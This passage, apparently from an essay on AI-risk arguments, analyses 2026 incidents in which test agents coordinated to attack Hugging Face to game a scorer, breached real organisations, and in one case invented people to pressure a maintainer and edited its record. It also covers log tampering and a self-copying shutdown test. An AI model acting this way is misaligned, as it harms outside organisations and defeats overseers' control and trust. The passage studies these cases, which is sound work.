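- **4–6 July:** Heavy activity by agents caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and replaced the affected system, which erased the messages.
- **7 July:** OpenAI restarted the tests with tens of thousands of agents.
- **8 July:** Agents set up new message boards.
- **11 July:** Hundreds of agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.
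- **12 July:** Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. METR could not find out why.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face shut out those that remained.

About 1,200 agents used the main board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, fewer than 4 per cent of all the agents joined in. But of the 533 that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. This suggests the overall rate was low more because few agents found the board than because many refused to join.

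Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with such tasks looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR had AI agents sort the apparent motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
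|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to understand the scorer for around 60 of them, and to find solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR did not have time to check this sorting in detail. The agents wrongly thought the scorer would check the record of their work and reject a pass obtained by cheating, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check. METR believes the agents could have got a perfect score days earlier by submitting answers they had already worked out.

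The agents understood the limits of their task. Several wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and one explained its decision by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part in what it called malicious activity. Another asked the board whether it could email a real researcher for access to some data, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering, or tricking a person into helping. METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none did.

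In most of the cases METR describes, these agents apparently understood what their makers meant, as Pinker thought any machine clever enough to be dangerous would, but they still acted against that intent.

Because the records were so long, METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and about 5 per cent of the attackers were running on the same model. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

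### Other breaches in 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. It also reported that Mythos 5 had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test by seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In 10 of the runs, or about 8 per cent, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The rate varied greatly between models:

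| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not 19 independent events. The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs, but that is weak evidence of safety. Even if all five behaved alike, their true incident rate could still be nearly 7 per cent by the 3/*n* rule.

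In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American reports that AISI still considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

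Other testers have found more cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to compromise outside systems in July and sometimes succeeded. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Nobody has published the total number of comparable runs, so we can't tell from these reports how often such incidents happen.

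### Ambition, or badly designed tests?

Critics of AI doom can explain these incidents without supposing that any agent was ambitious. Testers told the agents to break into computers, switched off safeguards, and sometimes set tasks that nobody could complete properly. The agents then did what they could to complete the tasks. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's agents as "just completing a task" and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", after the spirits in stories that grant a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

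The agents in AISI's test may not have known that their targets were real. AISI has mixed evidence on this and is still examining it. An agent that believes it is in an exercise has much less reason to hold back, so its actions may not show how it would treat targets it knew were real.

Faulty tests clearly contributed. Suppose an agent gets 100 points for passing and counts breaking its limits as a loss of 30. On a normal task it has a 60 per cent chance of passing honestly and an 80 per cent chance if it cheats:

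- Work honestly: 0.6 × 100 = 60
- Cheat: 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50

The agent works honestly. On an impossible task, honest work scores zero and cheating still scores 50, so the agent cheats. It would behave well on impossible tasks only if it counted breaking its limits as a loss of more than 80 points. Repairing the tests would prevent many incidents, but the agent would still give little weight to its limits. People will also give agents impossible tasks in ordinary work, and may not know in advance that the tasks are impossible.

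Impossible tasks were not the only cause. AISI found that agents took unsanctioned actions in some runs even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. Phan and colleagues deliberately made success look possible, and most of the agents they tested still cheated often. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting a system to act as its makers intend) as of security.

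Agents doing a narrow task broke limits to finish it, which fits Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, since instrumental convergence needs no ambition beyond the task. At Hugging Face, 66 of the 100 attackers that METR examined were interested in infrastructure or login details in general. Agents also gained unrestricted access to the internet, took over an outside customer's computing space, and obtained administrator control of one of OpenAI's internal systems. These things were useful for passing a test and would be useful for almost any other goal. Pinker observed in 2018 that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab, but by July 2026 agents had taken over a small part of one, apparently only to get a better score.

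The incidents give some support to the claim that intelligent agents will seek power when it helps with a task. Thorstad distinguishes this from the much stronger claim that agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity, which the incidents do not support. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any agent planned to seek that much power.

The critics are only partly right that people contained the harm. AISI stopped its tests within about an hour of its security alert, but by then the agents had been acting against real targets for up to three days. A human reviewer prevented the worst outcome, and AISI says the margin was sometimes narrow. At Hugging Face, agents reached private records and code before the company shut them out. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible only when it asked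 Hugging Face to cancel some login details and found they had already been cancelled. OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

The safeguards that companies use in public products would probably have helped. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that they would have detected the incident. OpenAI was judging its own product, but METR also thought the filters OpenAI had switched off would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. Treating AI as a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would mean repairing these defences and testing them again. AISI is doing this by restricting internet access and monitoring its tests as they run. But the incidents happened inside organisations that were testing the most capable models with their defences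 lowered, and those organisations will need to keep running such tests.

### Did the agents want to survive or rule?

The Hugging Face incident provides some of the best evidence that AI agents lack a survival instinct. Agents volunteered for experiments that could end their runs so that others would learn about the scorer. One coordinator allowed an experiment only if the agent accepted "permadeath", and the agent decided to go ahead. An animal with an evolved fear of death would not usually do this, so LeCun and Zador appear to be right that these systems lack a survival instinct.

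But the volunteers' behaviour is also consistent with the earlier shutdown calculation. Many of them believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did, so they had almost nothing to gain by staying on. One agent wrote that its utility was "maybe already near zero" and that sacrifice was rational. Another, which still expected to pass, cancelled its part in a similar experiment because of the risk to its task. These are only a few cases picked out by METR's AI analysts, but they suggest that an agent's willingness to stop can depend on what it still has to gain.

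Evidence that models will resist shutdown comes mainly from tests designed to look for it. TIME describes one from December 2024, in which an OpenAI model facing deactivation disabled its oversight and tried to copy itself to another computer. The testers had told the model to achieve its goal at all costs, so the result doesn't show what it would do without that instruction.

The agents' attempts at concealment were also limited. At least 20 per cent of those whose records METR examined clearly showed interest in altering those records, and about 7 per cent succeeded in making small changes as tests. Their stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid being caught by people, although Mythos 5 did try to deceive people in AISI's test. Unlike Bostrom's treacherous machine, these agents discussed their cheating openly in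 reasoning that investigators could later read.

Whether the agents lacked lasting aims is less clear. Each one stopped when its run ended, and none is known to have had a goal beyond its own test and those of its fellow agents. But an agent's work could outlast it. The agent that founded the main board at OpenAI passed its notes to a new agent with the same task, and that agent went on to direct hundreds of others. Later agents rediscovered the board after the attack ended and adopted some of its methods. An agent in AISI's test left accounts that other agents found and used.

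For a few days, OpenAI's agents had something like the culture that Pope credits for humans' leap in ability. METR thinks the agents achieved things together that one agent of similar ability could not have, even if it ran for a long time. So switching off one agent may not stop a project that others can continue.
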